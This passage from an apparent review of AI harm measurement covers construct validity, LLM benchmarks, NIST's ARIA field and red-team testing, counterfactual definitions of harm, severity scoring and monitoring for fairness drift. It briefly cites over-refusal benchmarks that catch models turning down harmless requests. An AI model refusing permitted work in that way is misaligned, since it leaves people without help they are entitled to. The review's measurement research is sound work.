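A universal threshold would not solve this. Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, describe an approach developed mostly at Google in which clinicians and developers set passing thresholds together for each application, according to its clinical risk. Suppose a health service expects 10,000 people with urgent conditions to consult a symptom checker each year, and half of those whom it wrongly reassures would seek help anyway. If the service will tolerate at most ten people a year delaying urgent care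 because of the tool, it can miss no more than 0.2% of urgent cases:

10,000 × 0.002 × 0.5 = 10

The calculation depends on an estimate of how many missed cases lead to delayed care. Nobody can work backwards to a threshold for a measure with no known link to harm, so criteria are scarce partly because these links have not been traced. The limit of ten people is a judgement about what is tolerable, and patients have as much right as clinicians to help set it.

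None of the 257 papers discussed how its measure could support long-term monitoring, although a few on energy and carbon built time into the measure. Evaluators could repeat most of the other measures fairly easily, but the papers give no guidance on how often to do so or how large a change should cause concern.

Self-reports make up 17.3% of the measures and include ratings of trust, perceived control and feeling dehumanised. The reviewers found it difficult to say which hazards these ratings indicate, because people's perceptions of a system often don't match how it performs. A caseworker can feel fully in control while accepting every wrong recommendation. But if an applicant says that an automated interview made her feel less than human, her report is fairly direct evidence of harm. Self-reports therefore seem more useful for identifying harm in how people experience their treatment than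 for judging whether a system works.

### Construct validity

A measure can have a clear threshold and a long record and still measure the wrong thing. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) brought the social sciences' methods for checking this to the study of algorithms. A construct is an abstract quality, such as need for medical care, that researchers can't observe directly and have to infer from things they can. Jacobs and Wallach treat construct validity, the extent to which a measure captures its construct, as a matter of degree.

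Reliability is whether a measure gives the same result when the construct hasn't changed. For example, a statistical model of teacher effectiveness gave Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with over 26 years' experience, 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. He is unlikely to have improved that much in a year. Anyone who tracks harm over time with a measure like this will see large changes when the harm hasn't changed.

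Jacobs and Wallach's most instructive example of validity is a type of model that US healthcare organisations use to choose patients for extra-care programmes. The programmes are meant for the patients with the greatest need, but many of the models predict future cost instead. Sicker people generally cost more, so cost looks like a plausible measure of need, and Jacobs and Wallach call this face validity. Content validity is whether a measure covers all of the construct and nothing else. Cost has a problem here because it also depends on access to care. Two equally sick patients will have different costs if one rarely gets to see a doctor.

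Obermeyer and colleagues examined one such model and found that only 18% of the patients it selected were Black. Given the large racial disparities in health in the United States, this suggested that the scores partly measured something other than need, a failure of discriminant validity. They also compared the scores with patients' actual health, which the model had not used. Black and white patients with the same predicted cost were not equally healthy, so the scores also lacked predictive validity. Two further aspects are hypothesis validity, which concerns whether the measurements support what researchers already know about the construct, and consequential validity, which concerns the effects of using them. Using these scores widened existing disparities.

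The remaining aspect, convergent validity, is whether a measure agrees with other measures of the same construct. Such agreement can mislead when the measures share a flaw. COMPAS, a tool some US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, counts a new arrest within two years as reoffending. Its scores would probably agree with those of other tools that rely on arrests, but all of them would miss crimes that lead to no arrest and count arrests of innocent people as reoffending.

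Predictive validity is most directly relevant to the missing traces. A measure used to warn of harm should predict harm that has been recorded separately. Nobody had shown that the component measures in the review did this.

Fairness is harder still to measure because people disagree about what it is. Defenders of COMPAS pointed out that Black and white defendants with high-risk scores reoffended at the same rate, while critics pointed out that the tool wrongly labelled Black defendants high risk more often. Both claims can be true. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 defendants in group A and 250 of 1,000 in group B reoffend, and that a tool labels 60% of the reoffenders in each group high risk.

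| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled high risk | 500 | 250 |
| Of these, reoffend | 300 (60%) | 150 (60%) |
| Do not reoffend, but labelled high risk | 200 of 500 (40%) | 100 of 750 (13%) |

People labelled high-risk reoffend at the same rate in both groups, but a person in group A who will not reoffend is three times as likely to get that label as such a person in the other group. When the groups' overall reoffending rates differ, an imperfect tool cannot equalise both the reoffending rate among people labelled high-risk and the error rates. Jacobs and Wallach argue that this is a dispute about values, and that conducting it in mathematical terms makes it hard for the people most affected to take part. An evaluator therefore has to state which idea of fairness a measure represents before reporting that a system has become more or less fair.

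### The same problem in newer benchmarks

Large language models have brought new measures called benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with a scoring method. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 of them. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) summarises their findings that more than half of the benchmarks had a contested definition of what they measured or no definition, and that slightly under half came with no justification or evidence of validity. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports from the same review that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

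Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested validity directly by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. If two benchmarks both measure bias, they should rank the models in a similar order. But rankings on bias benchmarks often agreed only weakly, and some pairs were negatively correlated.

On the bias benchmark BBQ, a model might read only that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and then have to answer which of them is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may choose John because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Model rankings by accuracy on BBQ matched rankings on reasoning benchmarks more closely than rankings on other bias benchmarks. The average correlation was 0.15 higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.23.

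BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model. As models get better at reasoning, their BBQ accuracy should rise from one release to the next, which could make bias seem to be steadily falling even if it had not changed.

The bias benchmarks could agree weakly and still be good, because, as Desai and colleagues point out, bias may have several separate dimensions on which models rank differently. They also did not remove the effect of general ability, which may raise scores on many benchmarks at once. But their method can also provide evidence that a benchmark works. Tests of over-refusal, designed to catch models that turn down harmless requests, ranked models in almost the reverse order of tests of refusing harmful requests, as one would expect if over-refusal tests measure a separate fault.

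### What the 791 measures leave out

Rismani and colleagues finished searching databases in August 2023 and collecting papers in February 2024, so their review largely predates this work on language models. They also concentrated on systems built for one application, while many people now use general-purpose models for many kinds of tasks. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), which maps the evaluation of general-purpose models, found 248 sources that evaluated models after release. Of these, 211 came entirely from third parties and 17 entirely from the companies that provide the models.

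The choice of databases probably also affects the main finding, that no measure was traced to harm. Medical and social researchers are more used to following people up than computer scientists are, and they mostly publish outside the two computing databases that the review searched. For example, Obermeyer and colleagues compared risk scores with patients' health, which is close to the kind of tracing the review found missing. The review would not have included their paper, because it appeared in *Science* and audited an existing model rather than proposing a measure. The main finding is therefore best read as describing how computing researchers propose measures. It is still serious, because developers tend to take their measures from that literature.

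The percentages also reflect how many measures have been proposed, regardless of how much each is used. A fairness ratio that thousands of companies compute every month counts the same as one that nobody has used since it was published. If fairness researchers simply tend to propose more variants, 46.4% would overstate how much attention fairness gets in practice.

The reviewers acknowledge that their coding involved interpretation. The same gap in error rates between two groups could count as allocative, representational or quality-of-service harm, and they followed the original paper's framing. They also assigned most transparency measures to social system harm. Another team might have classed a confusing explanation of a loan refusal as allocative harm, because it makes the refusal harder to challenge. Such choices would make the split between harm types look quite different. *Responsible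 AI measures dataset for ethics evaluation of AI systems* (Rismani, Davis and colleagues, 2025) provides the underlying data, so other researchers can test how much the coding affects the results. The finding that few measures have explicit criteria should depend less on such choices, because coders can check whether a paper states them.

### Why component measures are still worth having

Barocas and colleagues argued in 2021 that once a test of the whole system has revealed a harm, component tests help locate its cause. Rismani and colleagues accept this, and blame how people apply and interpret component measures rather than the measures themselves.

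Suppose a company's automated phone line makes Black callers repeat themselves twice as often as white callers. The company knows there is a problem but needs component tests to find out what to fix. It can count the hours of speech from each group in its training data, and test the recogniser on clear studio recordings and then on phone audio. If the two groups' error rates are equal in the studio and differ only on the phone, buying more studio recordings is unlikely to help.

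Developers can also run component tests before anyone uses the system, whereas a study of harm in use has to involve people who may be harmed. But component tests provide much weaker reassurance. Equal error rates in the studio wouldn't show that callers get equal service, and a developer who ran only these tests would never discover the repeated calls.

### Field testing and whole-system assessment

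The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried to test AI in conditions closer to actual use with a programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025) describe the pilot in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*. Five organisations submitted seven applications, each of which had to plan meals, plan travel or give information about a television series without spoilers.

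NIST tested the applications at three levels. Model testing used a fixed script of prompts. In red teaming, people tried to make an application break its rules. In field testing, people used the applications as an ordinary person might and then filled in a questionnaire. Specialists also annotated the dialogues, noting, for example, whether the application had released prohibited content or withheld permitted content.

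*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) combines annotations of 196 sessions with answers from 19 field testers and 51 red teamers in a measurement tree, a structure in which individual answers feed into scores for each question, then for each level of testing, and finally for the whole application. Scores run from 0 to 10, with higher scores meaning more risk.

| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
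|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| Television without spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

The overall score is the highest of the three. For the television application, the scripted test gave the lowest score and field testing the highest, as one would expect if problems emerge in use. The meal planner showed the opposite pattern. Its scripted test had only eight prompts, all about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, so its overall score of 6.30 is based on little evidence. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that users may have missed faults that annotators noticed, that the application may handle scripted prompts badly, or that the prompts may not resemble real requests. They do not rank the applications, partly because the method does not yet account for uncertainty.

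Self-reports and expert judgement also diverged in the detailed scores of the pilot report, NIST (2025). Field testers' answers on whether the television application had revealed spoilers produced a risk score of 0, while annotators gave the field sessions 3.26 for rule violations. One likely reason is that withholding permitted information also counted as a violation, and users can't easily notice what an application has left out. The pilot also summarised some field-testing answers by their median, which can be 0 even if several people saw spoilers. In 111 of 741 uncalibrated judgements, the annotators could not determine whether a violation had occurred.

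ARIA measured validity and reliability, or roughly whether an application did what its task required. NIST had described a larger aim for field testing, which was to show whether, how often and for whom an interaction had a positive or negative impact. Testers were asked on a questionnaire how likely they were to cook the recommended meal, but nobody checked whether a tester with an allergy cooked it and became ill. Each session also recorded only one encounter, so the pilot could not show how risks change as people get used to an application.

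The tasks' construct validity is also uncertain. NIST used spoilers as a stand-in for private, proprietary or dangerous information, and dietary restrictions as a stand-in for risks of personalisation such as harmful bias. These stand-ins keep testers safe, but an application that protects plot twists may still reveal a medical record. To justify using spoilers, NIST would need to show that applications that leak more spoilers also leak more private information.

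*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) covers more of the organisation. Under its framework, an outside assessor interviews everyone from an organisation's leaders to the communities its system affects, and rates both how the organisation built the system and the results. The researchers tried the framework on a government tool for allocating housing assistance and a private firm's tool for tagging documents, and interviewed six experts. Both trials found problems specific to the system. However, the team was testing its own framework, and did not try to establish that better processes lead to less harm, which would take longer studies in several fields.

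In healthcare, Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues want monitoring to eventually cover patients' health as well as a system's answers. They expect privacy rules and the separation of data between organisations to make this difficult. For example, a developer may have a record of its system telling someone that his chest pain was probably indigestion, while the hospital that treats his heart attack the next day has no record of the conversation.

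## Harm compared with what: baselines, duration and severity

Complete health records for every user could show a developer that people are worse off than they were. But an evaluator has to compare that change with a baseline before calling it a harm from the system.

Suppose a city gives unemployed residents an AI job adviser just as a recession begins. Over the next year, their average score on a well-being questionnaire falls from 60 to 55. Without the adviser, it would have fallen to 50. The residents have suffered a harm of 5 points compared with how they fared before, but they have gained 5 points compared with how they would have fared without the adviser.

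The advantage of the earlier-state baseline, 60, is that somebody measured it. It resembles the philosopher Matthew Hanser's account of harm as the loss of a basic good. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, object that this account cannot attribute a loss to a particular cause, so it treats deaths from a doctor's mistake and deaths from disease alike. In the example, using this baseline would count the recession's effects as harm by the adviser. It can also hide harm. If residents rise from 60 to 65 during a boom but would have reached 70 without the adviser, the earlier-state baseline shows a gain of 5 even though the adviser left them 5 worse off.

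The counterfactual baseline, 50, separates the adviser's effect from the recession's, but nobody can observe it. The city could estimate it by offering the adviser to a random half of the residents, as researchers have done with chatbots. The earlier state is still useful as a warning, because residents who have dropped to 55 may need help whatever the cause. Research on lending similarly distinguishes active harm, a fall from the present state, from relative harm, a worse result than another policy would have produced.

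### The counterfactual account

On the counterfactual comparative account, an action harms a person if and only if she would have been better off overall had nobody performed it. Richens and colleagues turn this into a formula. They replace "had nobody performed it" with a default action, which the evaluator chooses, and average over what might have happened under that default:

harm = Σ P(y\* would have happened under the default, given what did happen) × max(0, U(y\*) − U(y))

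Here y is the actual outcome, y\* is a possible outcome under the default, and U measures how good an outcome is for the person. The formula for benefit swaps the two utilities. For example, a resident scores 55 with the adviser. Without it, she would have scored 50 with probability 0.8 and 75 with probability 0.2. Her expected benefit is 0.8 × 5 = 4 and her expected harm is 0.2 × 20 = 4. The adviser makes no difference to her score on average, but there is a one-in-five chance that it lowered her score by 20 points.

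Richens and colleagues prove that expected benefit minus expected harm equals the difference in average outcome between the action and the default. Comparing averages therefore cannot show how much harm lies behind a net gain. In their example, a disease kills half of untreated patients. A gentle drug cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, while a risky drug cures 80% and kills 20%.

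| | Gentle drug | Risky drug |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who recover | 80% | 80% |
| Recover, but would have died untreated (benefit) | 30% | 40% |
| Die, but would have recovered untreated (harm) | 0% | 10% |
| Benefit minus harm | 30% | 30% |

The 10% figure is correct only if the patients the risky drug kills would have been as likely as the others to recover untreated. If they would all have died anyway, the harm is zero, and if they would all have recovered, it is 20%. A trial cannot show which is true, because no patient can be observed both with and without the drug. The job adviser's average gain of 5 points is ambiguous in the same way, since everyone could have gained 5, or half could have gained 20 while the other half lost 10.

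The distinction can affect decisions. Richens and colleagues applied their measure to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic, using a model of how symptoms respond to dose. They defined harm as any outcome worse than the patient would have had without the drug. A dose somewhat below the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90% and the average effect by only 2%. This result also depends on the model's assumptions about how the same patient would respond to different doses.

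### Preemption, failing to benefit and the choice of default

The philosopher Ben Bradley concluded in 2012 that harm is a "Frankensteinian jumble" and that clearer concepts should replace it. Two of his main reasons were preemption and the difference between harming people and failing to benefit them.

Preemption occurs when one cause produces a loss that another cause would otherwise have produced. Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs, and Eve would have stolen them if Alice hadn't. On the simple counterfactual account, Alice has not harmed Bob, because he would have lost the clubs anyway. The same puzzle can arise when software replaces people. Suppose a welfare office's new software wrongly refuses an applicant whom the old caseworker would also have refused. Compared with the old procedure, the software did her no harm, yet its refusal caused her to go without money the office owes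 her.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, reply that theories of causation have already solved this problem. Their test for a cause lets the evaluator undo an action while holding some other facts as they actually were. Eve did not in fact rob Bob. If we hold that fixed and undo Alice's theft, Bob keeps his clubs, so Alice caused the loss. Richens and colleagues reach the same verdict by leaving out any effect Alice's theft had through Eve. For the welfare office, this way of counting harm seems right for deciding whether the software wronged the applicant. The simple comparison is better for deciding whether to go back to caseworkers, since that would not have helped her.

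The other difficulty arises if Alice decides not to give Bob her golf clubs. He would have been better off with them, but few people would say she harmed him. Richens and colleagues answer that the default here is for Alice to keep her clubs. If she were a shop assistant and Bob had already paid, the default would be to hand them over, and keeping them would harm him.

Beckers and colleagues use a default level of well-being instead of a default action. On their definition, an action harms someone if the outcome is below that level and the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one. *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) adds an amount:

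harm = min(default level, outcome under the alternative) − actual outcome

If this difference is negative, the harm is zero. If there are several alternatives, the evaluator uses the one that gives the largest harm. Suppose the default for the residents is their earlier score of 60. If the only alternative to the adviser was no adviser, there is no harm, because the residents would have scored 50 instead of 55. If the city could have bought a better adviser that kept them at 58, the harm is 58 − 55 = 3. With a default of 50, there is no harm, whatever else the city could have bought.

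In an example from *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, a self-driving car comes up to a stationary car and steers into the safety fence, injuring its driver, Bob. Hitting the other car would have injured him more. The manufacturer considers two options, steering into the fence or doing nothing, and says it chose the lesser injury. Bob says there was a third option, because if the car had alerted him, he could have swerved around the obstacle unhurt. The paper's definition of harm shows that they disagree about which options were available, but it does not settle who is right.

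In another case, a diagnostic system misses an operable brain tumour and the patient dies. The system is more accurate than doctors overall, though a doctor would probably have caught this tumour. The family compares the death with what a doctor would have done for this patient, while the hospital compares it only with what could have happened under its policy of using the system.

The two research teams disagree about whose definition fails more often. Beckers and colleagues object that if the default is to leave patients untreated, a doctor who treats nobody counts as harming nobody. Richens and colleagues reply that this only means an action is no worse than itself, and that an evaluator who suspects neglect should choose standard care as the default.

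They in turn accuse Beckers and colleagues of finding harm too readily. In one example, an officer sees a soldier drowning in a river. One enemy sharpshooter will kill the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will kill him if the officer does not. The officer does nothing and the soldier dies, as he would have either way. But if the evaluator holds fixed that the sharpshooter waiting for a rescue never fired, a rescue would have saved the soldier, so under Beckers and colleagues' definition the officer harmed him.

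Their other counterexample matters more for monitoring. Alice steals from Bob, and Eve takes pity on him and gives him the same amount. Bob ends up where he started, so if that is the default level, he has not been harmed under the definition. Similarly, if a charity pays the rent of everyone the welfare software wrongly refuses, their well-being may never fall, and a series of scores will not show that anything went wrong.

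Harm still seems worth measuring despite these problems. Most of the examples become manageable once the evaluator states what the system is being compared with, and a city can publish results for several comparisons: with no system, with the previous procedure and with the best available alternative. People will still disagree about which of these the city owed its residents, and more data would not resolve that disagreement.

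### How long a harm lasts

A baseline can shift during an evaluation. *Quantifying Harm* describes a patient whose medication keeps her stable at a well-being of 0.5, where full health is 1 and death is 0. Surgery would cure her but might kill her. If the risk of death is 10% and the baseline is full health, the medication causes a harm of 0.5 and surgery an expected harm of 0.1. Beckers and colleagues think 0.5 becomes a reasonable baseline once she is used to the medication. The medication then causes no harm and surgery an expected harm of 0.05, so the choice that minimises harm switches from surgery to medication.

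This may suit a patient who does not want to gamble with a life she finds acceptable, but as a rule for monitoring, it would make slow declines look small. Suppose the residents' well-being falls by one point a year for five years, from 60 to 55, and would have stayed at 60 without the adviser. Against a fixed baseline of 60, the yearly shortfalls are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, for a total of 15 point-years. An evaluator who resets the baseline each year to the previous year's score finds a shortfall of 1 each year, for a total of 5.

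Adding up shortfalls in this way is the obvious method for including duration. A resident who is 2 points below her baseline for 20 weeks loses 40 point-weeks, while one who is 10 points below for 2 weeks loses 20. Under this method, the long, mild harm is twice as bad as the short, severe one.

Someone might reject that ranking because a 10-point drop can keep a person from leaving the house, while she might hardly notice a 2-point drop. An evaluator who gives deep losses extra weight could square each week's shortfall before adding. The mild harm then scores 4 × 20 = 80 and the deep one 100 × 2 = 200, which reverses the order. Duration may also deserve more weight than the sum gives it, since debts can grow and people can become exhausted when a problem persists. Evaluators cannot tell from the questionnaire which weighting is right, so it is better to publish each harm's depth and length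 alongside any total.

The ranking also depends on when the evaluator stops counting. After five weeks, the mild harm totals only 10 point-weeks, while the deep harm has already reached its final total of 20. The mild harm becomes the larger of the two after week 10. Short studies therefore tend to underrate long-lasting harms.

A permanent loss of 2 points adds 104 point-weeks every year, but that total leaves out part of what makes the loss bad. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) argues that irreversibility makes a harm worse because the harm cannot be repaired or compensated. The same error can be reversible for one person but not for another, since a late welfare payment does not undo an eviction. When some of the harm is irreversible, waiting another six months for a clearer trend allows harm that later corrections cannot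 undo.

### Adding harms to different people

Adding point-weeks across residents assumes that a point lost by one person matters as much as a point lost by another. Even if that is true, a total can hide unfairness, as Beckers and colleagues argue in *Quantifying Harm*. Two policies might each do 1 unit of harm to 1,000 people in a population of 100,000. Most people would object more to the policy if all 1,000 belonged to a poor minority than if they were chosen at random.

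One proposal is to list in advance the groups that no policy should harm disproportionately. A policy's score is the sum of individual harms, plus a penalty α if the average harm in any listed group exceeds the population's average by more than β. Suppose the average harm in a population of 100,000 is 0.01 and β is 0.1. If all the victims belong to a listed group of 5,000, that group's average is 0.2 and the penalty applies. If the victims were chosen at random, the group's average would be close to 0.01 and the penalty would not apply.

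The main weakness is the list, because an evaluator might include ethnic groups but overlook people with outdated records, who suffer most from the welfare software. The penalty is also the same whether a group exceeds the limit by a little or a lot.

The philosopher Alastair Norcross raised a harder problem. He says most people think one premature death is worse than any number of moderate headaches. But if headaches count for anything and harms add up, some number of headaches must outweigh a death. Beckers and colleagues suggest treating the person who dies as a group of one, so that the penalty applies. This works only while α is larger than the total harm of the headaches, and the number of headaches has no limit.

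Small risks are difficult for a different reason, because people may ignore them even when they add up to serious harm. In another example from Beckers and colleagues, driving at the speed limit carries a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal accident per trip, and driving 20% slower halves it. Most buyers still want a driverless car that drives at the limit. Beckers and colleagues can reproduce this preference by giving such small probabilities zero weight. An evaluator who did the same would be making a mistake if the cars make a billion trips, because driving at the limit would then cause about 500 more fatal accidents. Beckers and colleagues accept that policy-makers have to consider how people ought to treat risks as well as how they do.

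### Two proposals for scoring severity

Khan and Prithula set out the components of a severity score. They sort 66 types of harm into 11 categories and rate duration as 1 for short-term, 2 for medium-term (one to ten years) or 3 for long-term (generational or permanent). They also rank the categories by irreversibility, from environmental harm (hardest to undo) to financial or occupational harm (easiest). Finally, they consider how much duration and irreversibility matter under each of 11 ethical theories.

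Duration matters a lot in utilitarianism, because suffering accumulates, but little in deontology, which judges acts by whether they violate a duty. If a welfare office wrongly refuses someone benefits, a utilitarian will consider a year's delay in correcting the mistake much worse than a month's, while a deontologist may consider the wrong equally serious in both cases. Khan and Prithula say that severity rises sharply when a harm is both lasting and irreversible, but they give no formula for combining the theories' ratings. To get a single number, an evaluator would have to decide how far to trust each theory.

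The ratings are also too coarse for most monitoring. Harms that last 2 weeks and 20 weeks would probably both score 1. Each category has a single irreversibility rank, so a family's loss of its home over a wrongful debt gets the mildest rank if the evaluator classes the harm as financial. The published durations also seem to be matched to the wrong categories, since the entry for physical injury has a note about rebuilding infrastructure.

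Khan and Prithula report statistically significant agreement among the theories that every category is harmful. Their averages fit a scale on which direct concern scores 3, indirect concern 2 and conditional concern 1, and the test appears to check only whether the average is above zero. Every score was at least 1, so the test could not have failed to find agreement. The scores record the researchers' reading of the theories, which may be sensible, but the significance test adds no support for it.

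Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025), in *AI Harmonics*, do calculate a score. They used 816 annotations of incidents from a public collection called the AIAAIC Repository, in which experts had recorded the category of harm and the group affected. They then ranked nine groups by severity, from artists and content creators (1) to the general public (9). Users are at 6 and vulnerable groups at 7. For each category of harm, they plot the cumulative share of annotations against the severity rank and take the area under the curve. This works out as:

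score = (average severity rank − 0.5) / 9

If half of a category's annotations concern users and half the general public, the average rank is 7.5 and the score is 0.78. Political and economic harm scored highest, at 0.85, and financial and business harm lowest, at 0.51.

The severity ranks describe who was harmed, not how badly. An incident that kills an artist gets a 1, and one that briefly misleads the general public gets a 9. Vei and colleagues stress that this order is only illustrative and that users can choose another. They found that a few random swaps between neighbouring groups hardly changed which categories came out worst, but when they allowed any order, the score for political and economic harm could range from 0.13 to 0.86.

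The score does not measure how concentrated harm is, although Vei and colleagues present it that way. A category that affects only workers, at rank 5, scores 0.5, and so does one that affects all nine groups equally. Averaging the ranks also treats each step between neighbouring groups as the same size, although they say the score needs only an order of severity.

The score has no term for duration, so harm lasting an hour counts the same as harm lasting a decade. It is also a poor guide to change over time, because it uses shares of annotations rather than their number. If a category has 10 annotations for users and 10 for the general public one year, and the next year the number for users falls to 5 while the number for the public stays at 10, the average rank rises from 7.5 to 8 and the score from 0.78 to 0.83, even though fewer people may have been harmed. Anyone who tracks the score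 from year to year should also publish the number of incidents for each group.

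## Detecting harm when conditions change around a system

Disparities between groups can grow or shrink long after a model has passed its tests. Some of the most detailed evidence comes from a study of surgery on US veterans. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, trained models on data from 2013 to predict which patients would die, return to hospital unexpectedly or develop pneumonia within 30 days of an operation. They checked the models every quarter from 2014 to 2023. The study covers 1,739,666 surgical cases. Its models follow the design of a risk calculator that surgeons and patients use when deciding whether to operate.

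The models performed unequally for women and men from the start. Sensitivity, the share of patients with a complication whom a model flags as high-risk, was 18 percentage points lower for women than for men in the pneumonia model and 14 points lower in the readmission model. Women made up only 8% of the 2013 cases, so the pneumonia gap is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 to 34 points. Accuracy, the share of all patients whom a model classifies correctly, was higher for women because most patients have no complication, and among those patients the models correctly labelled a larger share of women than men as low-risk.

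The researchers also ran a second version of each model, which they recalibrated whenever its predicted risks drifted from actual outcomes across the whole patient population. They recalibrated the mortality model twice, the readmission model six times and the pneumonia model four times.

| Gap in accuracy | Size in 2013 | Original model, 2014–2023 | Updated model, 2014–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortality, women minus men | 12.5 points | Widened | Widened less |
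| Readmission, women minus men | 9.6 points | Widened | Returned to near its 2013 size |
| Pneumonia, women minus men | 9.0 points | Widened | Widened about as much |
| Readmission, Black minus White patients | −0.5 points | Stable | Stable |
| Pneumonia, Black minus White patients | 1.3 points | Moved against Black patients | Still moved against Black patients |

Updating restored fairness in some cases and worsened it in others. The worsening was in calibration, which is how closely predicted risks match actual complication rates. In the original pneumonia model, calibration deteriorated for men and stayed stable for women, so the gap between them narrowed. Updating improved the predictions more for men than for women, and in later years the gap was wider than it would have been without updating. The wider gap does not appear to have harmed anyone, since nobody's risk estimates got worse.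 Evaluators should therefore publish each group's figures along with the gap.

The researchers ran the models on past records, so no surgeon acted on the predictions. The study shows a hazard developing over ten years, but not how many patients it would have harmed.

Sampling error makes it hard even to tell whether an update narrowed a gap. Suppose a model's sensitivity is exactly 50% in two groups, and an audit samples 500 people with the condition from one group and 2,000 from the other. The two estimates will almost never match. Audits often report the size of a gap but not its direction, so chance differences don't cancel out, and the audit will find an average gap of 2 points where there is none. Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, calculate that if an update then raises sensitivity to 55% in the group with the smaller sample, the true gap grows by 5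 points but the audit will show an increase of about 3 on average. Averaging the results of ten such audits reduces the random error but does not correct this underestimate.

They also simulated 2,000 audits and analysed each with two standard methods for calculating a confidence interval. Switching from the first method to the second raised the number of correct firm conclusions from 78 to 376, but it also raised the number of wrong ones from 3 to 43. In 13 of those 43 cases, the conclusion was that updating had reduced a disparity when it had not.

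### How fairness drifts while the model stays the same

Drift can change which people a system is used on, how common the outcome is, or what a given set of facts implies about a person. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) describes a case of the first kind at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, where a model flags patients at risk of suicidal thoughts or a suicide attempt. In the model's first year, staff typically had to screen 19 flagged patients to find one true case. In February 2021 that number rose to 136 because the hospital had begun to apply the model to a much broader group of patients. Among the original group it was still 22. Someone who saw only the overall figure might have retrained a model that was working about as well as before.

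When an outcome becomes more common, some fairness measures move and others do not. Suppose a hospital's model flags 80% of patients who have a disease and 10% of those who don't. If 10% of a group has the disease, the model flags 17% of the group:

0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.17

If the disease spreads to 30% of the group, the model flags 31% of its members. It still flags 17% of a second group in which the disease stays at 10%. The model once flagged both groups equally often and now flags one almost twice as often as the other, although its error rates within each are unchanged. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves this in general for cases where the signs of the disease stay the same. The lender's acceptance ratio can also change while error rates stay the same, so a change in it does not by itself mean that the model has become less accurate for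 anyone.

Drift can also make a system fairer before any reform does. In Cook County, Illinois, property tax bills depend on assessed home values, which the county revises every three years. The county had long assessed cheaper homes at a higher share of their price than expensive ones. Liu (2026) estimates in *Fairness Drift* that in the southern suburbs in 2017, a home worth twice as much as another was assessed about 27% lower relative to its price. Over the next five years, prices nearly doubled in the cheapest fifth of neighbourhoods and rose by about a quarter in the most expensive fifth. The faster price growth lowered cheap homes' assessments relative to their prices, and the 27% gap shrank to 23% while the 2017 assessments were still in force.

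The county introduced a better model in the suburbs in 2023, and Liu detected no effect on the disparity. The same model had removed about half of the disparity in Chicago in 2021. In the suburbs, the market had already corrected part of the problem before the model arrived. The boom then stalled, which left the new values too high in neighbourhoods where prices had been rising fastest. A study of either place alone would have attributed some of the market's effect to the model.

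Liu concludes that changes in the market should trigger audits, rather than fixed dates. New York City requires a bias audit of hiring software every year, regardless of what has changed, and the EU's AI Act requires providers to keep monitoring high-risk systems but doesn't specify what should trigger a review. Liu's advice suits property tax, because house prices are public and an assessor can see when an audit is needed. A welfare office has no similar index showing when government records are going out of date, so it has to keep checking its own errors, and frequent checking has a statistical drawback.

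### Why repeated checks raise false alarms

An ordinary significance test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time somebody runs it on fresh data. With quarterly checks for ten years, the chance of at least one false alarm is much higher:

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.87

Testing all the accumulated data at each check slows the buildup of errors, because successive samples overlap, but does not stop it. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) simulated up to 1,000 observations with a known average and recalculated an ordinary lower confidence bound as the data came in. At any single sample size, the bound was wrong about 10% of the time, as intended, but the share of simulations in which it had been wrong at least once soon rose well above that.

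An evaluator who ignores this will keep investigating problems that don't exist and may stop taking alarms seriously. One remedy is to make each test stricter, so that the tests' chances of a false alarm add up to 5%. This is valid, but it treats overlapping samples as if they were unrelated, which makes real problems harder to detect than necessary.

### A test that allows constant checking

Podkopaev and Ramdas introduced a better test for deployed models. The evaluator chooses a loss, a number between 0 and 1 for each case, such as 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one. The baseline risk is the average loss over cases checked before deployment, and the running risk is the average loss over all cases since. The tolerance is the increase in risk that the evaluator will accept.

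Neither risk is known exactly, so the test uses cautious estimates of both. U is an upper bound on the baseline risk, and Lₜ is a lower bound on the running risk after t cases. The rule is to raise an alarm when

Lₜ > U + tolerance

Constant checking is safe because Lₜ is valid at all times simultaneously. If there is a 2.5% chance that U is too low and a 2.5% chance that Lₜ is ever too high, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, no matter how often anyone checks.

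Suppose a welfare office checks 2,000 decisions before launch and finds errors in 8% of them. A standard formula, Hoeffding's inequality, gives the margin to add for a 2.5% chance of error:

√(ln(1/0.025) / (2 × 2,000)) ≈ 0.030

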